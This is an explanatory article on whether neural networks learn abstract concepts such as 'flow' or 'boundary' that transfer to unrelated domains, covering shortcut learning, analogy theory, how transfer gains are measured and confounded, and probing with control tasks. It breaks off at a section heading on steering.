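# Do neural networks learn abstract concepts that transfer to unrelated domains?

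## What would it mean for a network to have a concept of "flow" or "boundary"?

Transfer learning is the practice of training a neural network on one kind of data and then using it on another. This often helps. For example, a network that has learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs usually needs fewer labelled pictures to learn bird species than a network trained from scratch. The reason is less clear. The network may have first learned features that are useful only for photographs, or something more general that would also apply to data that looks quite different. At the extreme, the question is whether a network trained on market prices could have learned anything, such as a notion of flow, that would help it predict the motion of water.

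A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the last hundred prices of a share. Each layer combines the numbers it receives in proportions set by its weights, applies a simple non-linear step and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a label or a forecast. The numbers in between are the network's activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's *representation* of that input. Training begins with random weights. An algorithm compares the output with the correct answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, and training keeps whatever reduces the error.

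*Pretraining* is a first, broad round of training on a source domain, usually with a lot of data. *Fine-tuning* is a later round on a target domain, usually with less. A *foundation model* is a large network pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The fair comparison for any pretrained network is the same architecture trained from scratch, meaning from random weights and on the target data alone. Sometimes the pretrained network does worse, which is called *negative transfer*.

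### Right for the wrong reason

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes appear and nothing useful about what they look like.

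At least three rules fit those training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network's *inductive bias*, the kind of function a learner tends to choose when the data leave several possible, determines which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

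Position here is a *surface statistic*, a regularity in the raw form of the data that predicts the answer well in one domain without capturing what causes it. An *abstract variable* is a quantity or relation, such as rotation or being inside, that keeps its meaning when the raw form changes. A network that relies on either one will score well on pictures from the same source as the training data. Telling the two networks apart requires *out-of-distribution* pictures, which are drawn from conditions that the training data did not cover.

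The same failure occurs in serious applications. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors worked at hospitals outside their training data. According to Geirhos and colleagues, performance on scans from new hospitals was surprisingly low. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well just from how common it was there.

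Jo and Bengio (2017) stated the worry in general form in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. They removed some of the spatial frequencies from small photographs, keeping the objects easy for people to recognise, then trained convolutional networks on one version and tested them on the others. Accuracy differed by up to 28% between versions, and increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 hardly helped. Training on all the versions together closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the networks the concepts in the images. Their doubt seems right, because passing a test on altered data shows that a network can cope with that alteration, but it may not cope with others.

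Newer and larger networks still have this problem. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard set of photographs so that each class of object tended to have its own JPEG compression setting, a difference largely invisible to the eye. As they strengthened the link between class and setting, the trained networks became more accurate on test images with the same link. Once the link was strong, the networks also became clearly less accurate on the original test images.

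"Surface" does not always mean texture, though researchers often equated the two after a series of results on images of cats with elephant skin. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that convolutional networks trained on everyday photographs relied mostly on local shape. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. The cue a network relies on seems to depend on the field its images come from, so it has to be tested case by case.

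### What an analogy carries over

The psychology of analogy gives the clearest account of what could transfer to a new domain if surface statistics do not. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguished *attributes*, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from *relations*, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). In her theory, someone making an analogy matches the objects of a familiar domain with those of a new one, drops the attributes, and tries to keep the relations.

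An analogy carries over only some relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than its planets, but when people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over "more massive than" and not "hotter than". Gentner argues that this is because mass belongs to a connected system, in which mass, attraction, distance and orbit constrain one another, while temperature is not part of that system. She called this preference for connected systems *systematicity*. Relations between relations, the most important of which is "causes", hold such a system together.

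Her comparison of heat with water shows the rules at work. Someone who wants to understand how a warm house cools in winter pairs water with heat, the vessel with the house and its lid with the roof. Suppose they know two things about water: that a vessel holding it has a lid on top, and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. Both could carry over, but the second is a causal chain, and systematicity selects it. In Gentner (1990), *Metaphor as Structure Mapping*, the same idea appears in a form that goes back to the physicist Sadi Carnot, who in 1824 explained heat by a waterfall:

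- a difference in level, given a path, causes water to flow;
- a difference in temperature, given a path for heat, causes heat to flow.

This pattern leaves out wetness, weight and transparency and keeps three roles (a difference, a path and a movement) that entirely different things can fill. A network with this concept of flow would represent those roles in its activations, whichever substance filled them. That is a difficult standard to meet, and Gentner's theory includes no method for meeting it. Gentner described knowledge as explicit statements about labelled objects, whereas a network's activations are unlabelled.

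Analogies can also mislead. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) quotes an introduction to electricity that pictures wires as pipes, the wall socket as a high-pressure source and the switch as a valve. The analogy teaches a good deal, but a learner who carries over all of it will expect current to pour out of a cut wire as water pours out of a cut pipe, when in fact the current stops. This is one way negative transfer can arise.

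### Near and far

Educational psychologists have studied transfer in people for over a century, and machine learning shares much of their vocabulary. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) illustrate *near transfer* with a mechanic repairing a new model of car whose engine is much like the old ones. They illustrate *far transfer* with a chess player applying "take control of the center" to politics or investment. They add that near and far are intuitive notions with no strict measure. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) separates nine dimensions along which two situations can differ and rejects any single estimate of how strong far transfer is.

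For networks, the most useful dimension is the form of the data. Transfer is near if the source and target data have similar forms, and far if they don't. A forecasting model that moves from share prices to electricity demand changes subject, but its input is still a sequence of single numbers, so the transfer is near. Moving from share prices to the velocity of water at every point on a grid changes both subject and form, so the transfer is far. Reports of transfer between "unrelated domains" often describe near transfer, and they provide little evidence about far transfer.

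Research on human learning gives no reason to expect far transfer by default. Edward Thorndike tested the old belief that Latin trains the mind by comparing pupils who had taken it with pupils who had not, and found that the Latin pupils did no better in their other subjects. He concluded that learning carries over only where two tasks have "identical elements". Perkins and Salomon accept this but add that the identical elements can be very abstract. For example, arteries and electrical grids both branch because they have to deliver something to many points across a region, even though blood and electric current are very different.

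People tend to miss such elements. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case and could draw on popular films they had seen. When the case resembled a film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying situation matched.

Networks also show a gap between familiar and new tasks. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes a video-generating network trained on large numbers of artificial visual puzzles. The researchers tested it on fresh examples of the puzzle types in its training set and on types it had never seen. More training data improved both scores up to a plateau, but a consistent gap remained between them. Even the new types were fairly similar to the training puzzles, since all the puzzles came from the same kind of generator and had a similar simplified look.

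### Several things called "boundary", several called "flow"

Researchers use each of the words "flow" and "boundary" for several different things, and a network could easily learn one of these meanings without the others. The shared word is therefore no evidence that a network represents them with a shared variable. One of the meanings below involves a *partial differential equation* (PDE), a rule for how a quantity spread over space changes with time.

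| Word | Sense | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Edge in an image | A line along which brightness or colour changes sharply |
| Boundary | Limit of an enclosed region | A closed line that separates inside from outside |
| Boundary | Wall condition in a PDE | A rule that the solution must obey at the rim of the space, for example that fluid touching a wall does not move |
| Boundary | Break in a sequence | A moment when the process behind a sequence changes, as when a calm market turns volatile |
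| Flow | Movement of stuff | The amount of water, heat or other matter that passes a place in a given time |
| Flow | Rotation within a fluid | How fast, and in which direction, a small parcel of fluid is spinning |
| Flow | Net movement of orders or money | Buying minus selling over some interval |

A handful of neighbouring pixels is enough to find an edge. Enclosure depends on the whole outline, because a ring with a single gap no longer encloses anything, and no small patch of the picture is enough to show whether the ring is closed. A good edge detector may therefore not represent containment. A wall condition in a fluid simulation is a rule about behaviour and need not be visible. Two simulations can have walls in the same place while the fluid sticks to the wall in one and slides along it in the other. A third may have no wall at all, and fluid that leaves on the right comes back in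 on the left. A break in a sequence does not involve space. At most, all four have in common that something differs from one side to the other, which is too general to help much with predicting anything.

"Flow" splits in the same way. In two dimensions, with *u* the horizontal and *v* the vertical velocity, the local rotation (physicists call it vorticity) is

ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y,

or how quickly *v* changes as one moves to the right, minus how quickly *u* changes as one moves up. A river that moved at the same speed everywhere would carry a great deal of water with zero rotation. Water turning steadily in a round bucket has rotation everywhere while none of it leaves the bucket. A network could track one of these quantities and be blind to the other.

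The market sense of "flow" is even further from the fluid sense. Water that leaves a tank lowers the level there and ends up somewhere else. Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so "money flowing into" a share does not accumulate in it; measures of order flow generally track whether buyers or sellers initiated the trades. The two senses still share some relational structure. An imbalance of orders tends to move a price, much as a difference in pressure tends to move water, and that comparison would fit Gentner's rules. But a single series of prices has no plane in which anything could rotate. Some models of prices also share mathematics with diffusion, but that is a separate link that does not depend on the word "flow". Anyone who claims that a network transferred flow from markets to fluids has to specify which of these quantities it transferred.

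### Readable, used, useful elsewhere

"The network has a concept of rotation" can mean three things, from weakest to strongest. A variable for rotation may be *readable*, meaning that an observer can recover it from the activations. The network may *use* that variable to produce its output. Or the variable may *help elsewhere*, by improving results in a domain on which the network has not been trained. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for a weaker one does not establish a stronger one.

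A value can be readable from a network's middle layer even if the network doesn't use it to compute the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three whole numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One unit in its middle layer computes *i* + *j*, another *i* + *j* + *k*, and another *k*. The output copies *i* + *j* + *k* and gives the other two units a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the middle layer holds 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. An observer can read *i* + *j* from the middle layer without error, but replacing the 5 with any other number would leave the output at 9.

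In a large network nobody can check the weights by eye, so the usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from the activations. Even the claim that a variable is readable needs care, because the probe may have found something that only correlates with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of part of speech, which correlates with word frequency, so a probe trained to read part of speech may be reading frequency instead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for whether a statement is true, which did poorly on negated statements. This suggests they had picked up something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

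Stojnić and colleagues measured readability and interference separately for camera settings. For readability, they trained a linear classifier to predict the settings from a network's representations. For interference, they measured how much camera type affected searches for another picture of the same subject, by varying whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. Interference was consistently greater in networks trained on images with a stronger link between subject and camera settings, but the results for readability were less clear. So the two measures can diverge in practice as well as in a toy example.

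A concept that is used in one domain can fail to help in another for a different reason. Perkins and Salomon recount experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and a story about three monsters passing crystal globes that follows logically equivalent rules. People who had worked out a strategy for one version usually did not recognise the connection or apply the strategy to the other, but they could once somebody pointed the connection out. They had a working strategy, but it was tied to the form in which they had met the problem.

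A network can be tied even more closely to the form of its data. Suppose a fluid simulator computes rotation in one of its layers and depends on the result. It will have learned to compute rotation from differences between velocities at neighbouring grid points, because its data came in that form. If it is given a series of prices instead, its early layers will take differences between whatever numbers are adjacent, and the activations that tracked rotation will no longer track anything in particular. Fine-tuning might build a new route from the prices to those activations, or it might overwrite them. If rotation has no counterpart in the target domain, even a perfect representation of it won't help there.

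Pretraining can improve a network's score in a new domain for reasons unrelated to a shared concept, for instance by leaving the weights in a range where further training goes faster. A better score alone therefore doesn't show that the network is reusing a concept of rotation. To show that, an experimenter would have to disturb only the variable that encodes rotation and see the improvement shrink.

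## How is transfer between domains measured, and what can be mistaken for it?

A basic transfer experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a source and a target, and set some target examples aside for the final test.
2. Pretrain a network on the source.
3. Adapt it with *M* training examples from the target.
4. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same *M* examples, starting from random weights.
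5. Measure the error of both networks on the examples set aside.

The gain from pretraining is the percentage of the from-scratch error that it removes:

G = 100 × (E_scratch − E_finetuned) / E_scratch

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this ratio, without the factor of 100, for networks that predict physical systems. They compare only networks of matched size, because a bigger network's advantage could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of pretraining.

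Suppose someone pretrains a network on market prices and adapts it to predict the motion of water. With *M* = 100 examples, the from-scratch network has an error of 0.40 and the pretrained one 0.20, so G is 50%. With *M* = 100,000, the errors are 0.050 and 0.049, and G is 2%. If the pretrained network had instead ended at 0.055, G would be −10%, which is negative transfer. (All these numbers are invented.)

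The gain shrinks because many rules fit a hundred examples, and the starting weights strongly influence which one the network learns. A hundred thousand examples exclude most of those rules, so the two networks end up with similar ones. A concept may have transferred even if the gain vanishes at large *M*. In that case, the network could also have learned the concept from enough target data.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) measured such a decline in *Transfusion*. They pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet (about a million labelled photographs), then adapted it to detect a diabetic eye disease in retinal images. The scores below are the probability that the network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column applies the gain formula to the shortfall from 100%.

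| Retina images used | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 94.6% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 22% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.7% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 2% |

The decline is sometimes only partial. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) trained networks to generate medical scans and measured how far the statistics of the generated images were from those of real scans. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced this distance by 30 points when they used a quarter of their roughly half a million scans, and by 19 points, from 55.5 to 36.5, when they used all of them. By a rough extrapolation, which they call illustrative, a network trained from scratch would need about ten times more scans to catch up.

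Researchers also measure transfer by how much target data or training time it saves. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a short warm-up on artificial symbol sequences let a language model perform as well as usual on a large collection of web text with about 45% less of that text. Raghu and colleagues found that pretrained networks trained faster than networks trained from scratch, even where their final scores were almost the same.

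### Zero-shot, frozen or fine-tuned

Zero-shot use means running the pretrained network on the target with no further training, so *M* is zero. Success is strong evidence that the network already had what it needed. But this works only if the source and target have the same form of input and output. For example, a network that takes one price per time step cannot take as input the velocity of water at every point on a grid.

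In the frozen design, the experimenter keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a new output layer. That layer is simple, so good results must depend largely on the pretrained features. Bad results are harder to interpret because they can have more than one cause. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) distinguishes between features that are too specific to the source domain and damage from splitting the network between neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during training.

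Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, demonstrate another cause of poor results from a frozen network. They re-encoded a network's representations with a different reversible transformation for each input. No information was lost, but no single output rule worked for all the representations any more, and their score for reuse on new tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.02. Undoing the transformations restored the original score. Poor results therefore don't show that the network lacks the relevant variable.

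A high score on the source task does not show that what a network learned will transfer. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of networks whose accuracy on the source task differed by less than half a percentage point on average. One network in each pair had received extra training to preserve distinctions that later tasks would need. When both had to learn new tasks from a few examples, the network with the extra training scored 0.17 higher on average. In a related comparison, an advantage of the same size fell to 0.02 when the networks were trained on all the target data, and the confidence interval included zero.

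Full fine-tuning lets all the weights change and often gives the best results. Raghu and colleagues found that it beat frozen features with only 5,000 retina images. But fine-tuning also makes the source of a gain hardest to trace, because the network can overwrite what it learned in pretraining.

Far transfer complicates the last two designs because moving a network from prices to water requires a new input layer as well as a new output layer, and these may learn much of the task themselves. The frozen comparison then needs a second network with the same new layers, but with its middle layers fixed at random weights. If both networks do equally well, the pretraining didn't help.

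### The scale of the weights

Pretraining changes the size of a network's weights as well as their pattern. Weights of a suitable size can speed up later training, whatever the source data were about. To test for this, Raghu and colleagues computed the mean and variance of the pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights with the same mean and variance. The new weights have the same scale as the pretrained ones but none of the learned features.

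The scale alone sped up training considerably and explained part of the gain in accuracy. With 10,000 retina images, the network trained from scratch scored 93.3%, the one given only the right scale scored 94.4%, and the one given the real pretrained weights scored 94.8%, so the scale accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain. With 50,000 images, it accounted for about half. These fractions are rough because the differences are at most 1.5 percentage points, but without this control an experimenter would have credited the whole gain to visual features.

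Later experiments on other networks found the opposite. Georgiou and colleagues applied the same control to their image generators and got worse results than with ordinary random weights, with a distance of 62.6, compared with 41.3 from scratch and 32.3 with pretraining. In language models, *Procedural Pretraining* reports that accuracy dropped sharply when the pretrained weights were shuffled within each layer, which preserves their sizes exactly. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tried both shuffled and redrawn weights, and both did significantly worse than the intact ones. Scale alone doesn't explain these gains. But it could still matter in combination with the right pattern of weights, and a control that does worse than ordinary random weights may be harmful for other reasons.

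Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, ran the complementary test, in which they kept the learned pattern but undid the change in scale. They measured how much faster a small convolutional network memorised random labels for photographs after various kinds of pretraining. During pretraining on other random labels, the last layer's weights grew about 24-fold. Transferring only that layer sped up training, but the effect disappeared when they shrank the weights to their original size. The convolutional layers' weights grew by only 14%, and shrinking them back made almost no difference to the speed-up from transferring those layers.

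The scale of a network's initial weights can also affect whether it reuses its pretrained features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives exact results for a type of network simple enough to solve mathematically. If the earlier layers of such a network start pretraining with relatively small weights, it can both reuse its pretrained features and refine them during fine-tuning. Two experiments with the same source and target could therefore give different results for transfer because their initial weights were scaled differently.

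### Noise as a source

A learned pattern in the weights need not be a concept. Yu and Guth also pretrained their network on images in which every pixel had a random colour, with random labels. These images contain no edges, objects or textures, yet pretraining on them helped the network memorise labels for real photographs faster. For some lengths of pretraining, an epoch (one pass through the data) on noise saved more than one epoch of later training. Some of the benefit remained even when they generated new noise for every epoch, so no image was repeated. Their evidence comes from a single small architecture and concerns the speed of memorising, so it doesn't establish that pretraining on noise makes a network more accurate on new data.

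In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them, using blocks as small as a single pixel. Small blocks destroy shapes but leave the set of pixel values unchanged. On photographs and clip art, an ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy advantage over one trained from scratch shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the pretrained network was reusing visual features. On quick line drawings, the advantage showed no such decline. The pretrained network still trained fairly fast as the blocks got smaller, while the network trained from scratch slowed down drastically.

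Neyshabur and colleagues attributed the benefits that remained after shuffling to low-level statistics of the data. Pretraining on Yu and Guth's noise still sped up training, even though its pixel statistics differed from those of photographs, so the speedup doesn't require shared statistics either. At least when measuring speed, a pretrained network should also be compared with one pretrained on noise of the same form. For the market example, that noise could be price series with their time order shuffled.

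Shinnick and colleagues used a stricter control, one almost identical to the source being tested. Before training small language models on text, they trained some on the workings of a stack, a memory from which the last item stored comes out first. As the control, they trained others on a queue, where the first item stored comes out first. After "store A, store B, remove one, store C", the stack holds A and C, while the queue holds B and C. The two kinds of data look nearly the same, and after training on text both models predicted text about equally well. On questions that require several dependent steps, the stack model beat a model trained only on text by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, while the queue model did worse than the text-only model. The benefit was therefore specific to the stack, since general practice with such sequences would have helped the queue model too.

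Even for ordinary images, it is unclear which features produce the benefit. Georgiou and colleagues trained linear probes to identify disease type from their smallest generator. The probes were about equally accurate (56%) whether or not the generator had been pretrained, although the pretrained one produced far better images. A measure of spatial organisation, based on how much more similar neighbouring patches are than distant ones in the network's representation, accounted for about two thirds of the benefit. This is a correlation across twelve networks, and nobody tested whether disrupting the spatial organisation makes the images worse.

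The generators also did better with a source that looked less like the target. For brain scans, pretraining on ImageNet gave a distance of 31.7 (lower is better), compared with 36.7 for pretraining on other medical scans. ImageNet is larger and more varied, so this doesn't show that dissimilar sources are better in general. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* found that the benefit of transferred features decreased as the two tasks became less similar.

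### A weak baseline

Since G compares two errors, it also rises when the from-scratch network, the baseline, performs worse than it could. This can happen if an experimenter tunes the training settings for the pretrained network and reuses them for the baseline. One setting can be enough, as in a dispute over frozen language models that depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Experimenters can avoid this problem by tuning both networks with equal effort. Shinnick and colleagues tuned the settings for the baseline alone and then used them for every model, which if anything favours the baseline.

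In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters across more than fifty tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. Many foundation models in these fields had been compared mainly with one another. On the genomics tasks, an ordinary convolutional network trained from scratch averaged 0.69, below the best foundation model's 0.73. After an automated search tuned its filter widths, filter spacings and training settings, the network averaged 0.76, higher than any of the foundation models.

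For time series, the baseline was linear autoregression, a century-old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Previous comparisons had limited it to five past values. When Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, usually the maximum length available, it matched or beat every open-source foundation model they tested. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that an apparent benefit of pretraining can depend heavily on one restriction in the baseline.

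These baselines had different architectures from the foundation models, so they don't show that nothing transferred. A large network may gain a lot from pretraining and still only match a simpler one trained from scratch. In the retina experiments with 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, while a network about a third of its size scored 93.6% from scratch. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore made up for using a network that was too big for the data. Comparing the same architecture with and without pretraining tests whether anything transferred. The best available alternative is the right baseline for deciding whether pretraining was worthwhile.

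### Overlap and coverage

If some target test examples, or close copies of them, were in the source data, a good score may reflect memory rather than transfer. The direct control is to remove them from the source data. Another is to compare sources that overlap less and less with the target. Yu and Guth pretrained on the same photographs as the target, then on different photographs of the same kind, and then on noise. In the first two cases, after a short warm-up, each epoch of pretraining saved about one epoch of later training, so it made little difference whether the photographs were the same.

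Even when no example is duplicated, the source data may be so broad that it contains something similar to almost any target. Miles Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Cambridge who works on foundation models for science, suggested in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025) that language models seem to cope with unfamiliar situations because they have "kind of turned everything into an in-distribution prediction problem". This is not a problem for someone who only wants good predictions, and Cranmer wants to achieve the same with scientific data. But if he is right, success on an apparently new subject is weak evidence that the network has learned an abstract variable, because it may only be combining similar cases it has already seen. Cranmer offered this explanation in an interview and did not test it.

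Testing transfer requires knowing what the training data covered. Chu and colleagues generated physical data with five levels of complexity in the starting state and five levels of change between frames. They trained networks on three of the 25 combinations and tested them on all 25. Compared with training from scratch, pretraining increased the error in 37.5% of the pairings of architecture and equation. This design shows which conditions were included in the final training, but not what the pretraining data had covered. Overlap is easier to rule out with artificial sources like the stack, because a list of storage operations contains nothing like a question about the world.

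### A bound on the target error

Learning theory offers a guarantee for some kinds of transfer. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered predictors that sort inputs into two classes. For any predictor *h* from a chosen set *H*, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left-hand side is the error of *h* on the target. The terms on the right are:

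- ε_S(h), the error of *h* on the source;
- d(S, T), the divergence between the two domains, which is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in *H*, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs;
- λ, the source error plus the target error of the single predictor in *H* that does best on both together.

If the source error is 5%, the divergence is 0.2 and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%. In practice, researchers estimate the divergence from a finite sample, which adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the sample grows.

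Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence without task labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the divergence is near 0, and if it never makes a mistake, the divergence is 2. The bound includes half the divergence, so at 2 it guarantees only that the error is at most 100%, which is useless. λ covers the case where the domains look alike but require opposite answers. No predictor then does well on both, so a low source error doesn't help.

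The theorem assumes that source and target inputs belong to one space, so that the same *h* can take either. A list of a hundred prices and a grid of velocities belong to different spaces, so the divergence and λ are undefined until someone chooses how to map both domains into a common space. The values of both terms depend on that choice. For example, mapping every input to the same point makes the domains indistinguishable and the divergence zero, but every predictor must then give the same answer for every input. If the two classes are equally common in each domain, that answer is wrong half the time in each, so λ is 50% + 50% = 100%. A useful mapping would have to make prices and velocities look alike while preserving the information needed for prediction in both domains, and the theorem gives no way to find one.

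Even when the bound applies, it is only an upper limit, so transfer may work well even where the bound doesn't guarantee it. The bound also covers a predictor trained on the source alone, but Ben-David and colleagues extended the analysis to training on a mixture of source and target data. The more weight the learner gives to the target data, the less the divergence and λ matter. With plenty of target data, the learner can rely on it almost entirely and gains little from the source.

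### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, states that every learning algorithm has the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. Suppose there are four inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen three of the labels. The fourth label could be 0 or 1, so any guess is right for one possible labelling and wrong for the other, which makes the average error 50%. Pretraining can change the guess but not this average, so the theorem might seem to rule out transfer between unrelated domains.

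The theorem therefore implies that pretraining that helps on some targets must hurt on others. But the average gives equal weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings are patternless, like a list of coin tosses. Real domains account for a tiny and unusual fraction of them. For example, the velocity of water usually varies smoothly across space, so a network biased towards smooth functions will predict it better than one without that bias. Pretraining on market prices could strengthen a bias that also suits water or one that suits only markets, and the theorem allows both.

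## How can an abstract variable be found inside a network?

To find out whether a network has learned a particular variable, researchers look for it in the network's activations, usually with a linear probe. Training a probe for rotation in a fluid simulator takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many frames of moving fluid and calculate the true rotation at a chosen point in each frame.
2. Record one layer's activations for each frame, as a list of numbers *a*.
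3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring the weighted sum *w·a* + *b* as close as possible to the true rotation. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Check the predictions on frames left out of step 3.

If the probe predicts rotation well, rotation can be read from that layer. For a yes-or-no variable such as "clockwise", the probe outputs yes when the sum is above zero. The weights also define a candidate *concept direction*, a vector in activation space along which the network appears to encode one concept. In a well-known case, probes recovered the state of the board from networks trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello.

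Like poor transfer from a frozen network, a poor probe result doesn't show that the variable is absent, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often read it that way. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, might still find it. But a flexible probe can also learn to compute the variable itself, so its success doesn't show that the original network represents the variable. With enough examples, a large network trained on raw pixels would learn to recognise cats, even though the pixels don't contain the concept of a cat.

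### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language network, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always have tag 17 and "run" tag 3. These tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

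| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

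Control tasks may be flawed because they rest on the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe, when a representation that makes words easy to identify also helps. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes this problem for a probe that used a prompt to the language model instead of a separate classifier. The probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

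Other controls use labels that a probe cannot reproduce by memorising words. One task in *Refit the Probe* (2026) is parity, which is whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones. Probes trained on the correct labels scored above 99.9%, while control probes trained on the labels of other sequences scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing. A result like this leaves little doubt that the variable can be read from the network, but the network may still not use it.

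### Readable but unused

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, uses the directions that probes find for birth year. They gave it 8,000 prompts, each a name followed by "was born in 19", and trained linear probes to read the birth year from the 4,096 activations at the end of the name. Then they swapped values between people. Suppose Anna was born in the 1920s and Ben in the 1980s. They ran Anna's prompt, changed the activations along the probe's direction to match Ben's value, and left everything else alone. If the network uses that direction, the decade digit it predicts for Anna should move from 2 towards 8.

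| How they found the direction | Error in reading birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Linear probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Training on the results of swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The reading error is a fraction of the total variance in birth year. The swap error is the mean squared distance, in decades, between the network's prediction and Ben's decade. For the probe that read birth year best, the swap error is 13.7, the same as without any swap, so the direction it found had no effect on the answer.

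The reason lies in how an ordinary probe sets its weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by a set of uncorrelated directions and show that the probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the variable / (variance along the direction + λ/*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose the activations vary a lot along one direction, with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and hardly at all along another, with variance 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. (These numbers are invented.) The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the chance correlation dominates its direction. With λ/*n* = 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01.

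Emneby and colleagues measured the reading error on the same people they had used to train the probes, so some of the ordinary probe's accuracy must be overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same pattern in a small network for which they could use every possible input sequence up to a certain length. Penalising large weights isn't guaranteed to fix the problem, because they chose the penalty strength that gave the best results in the swaps, and someone who skips the swaps wouldn't know which strength to choose.

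### Steering

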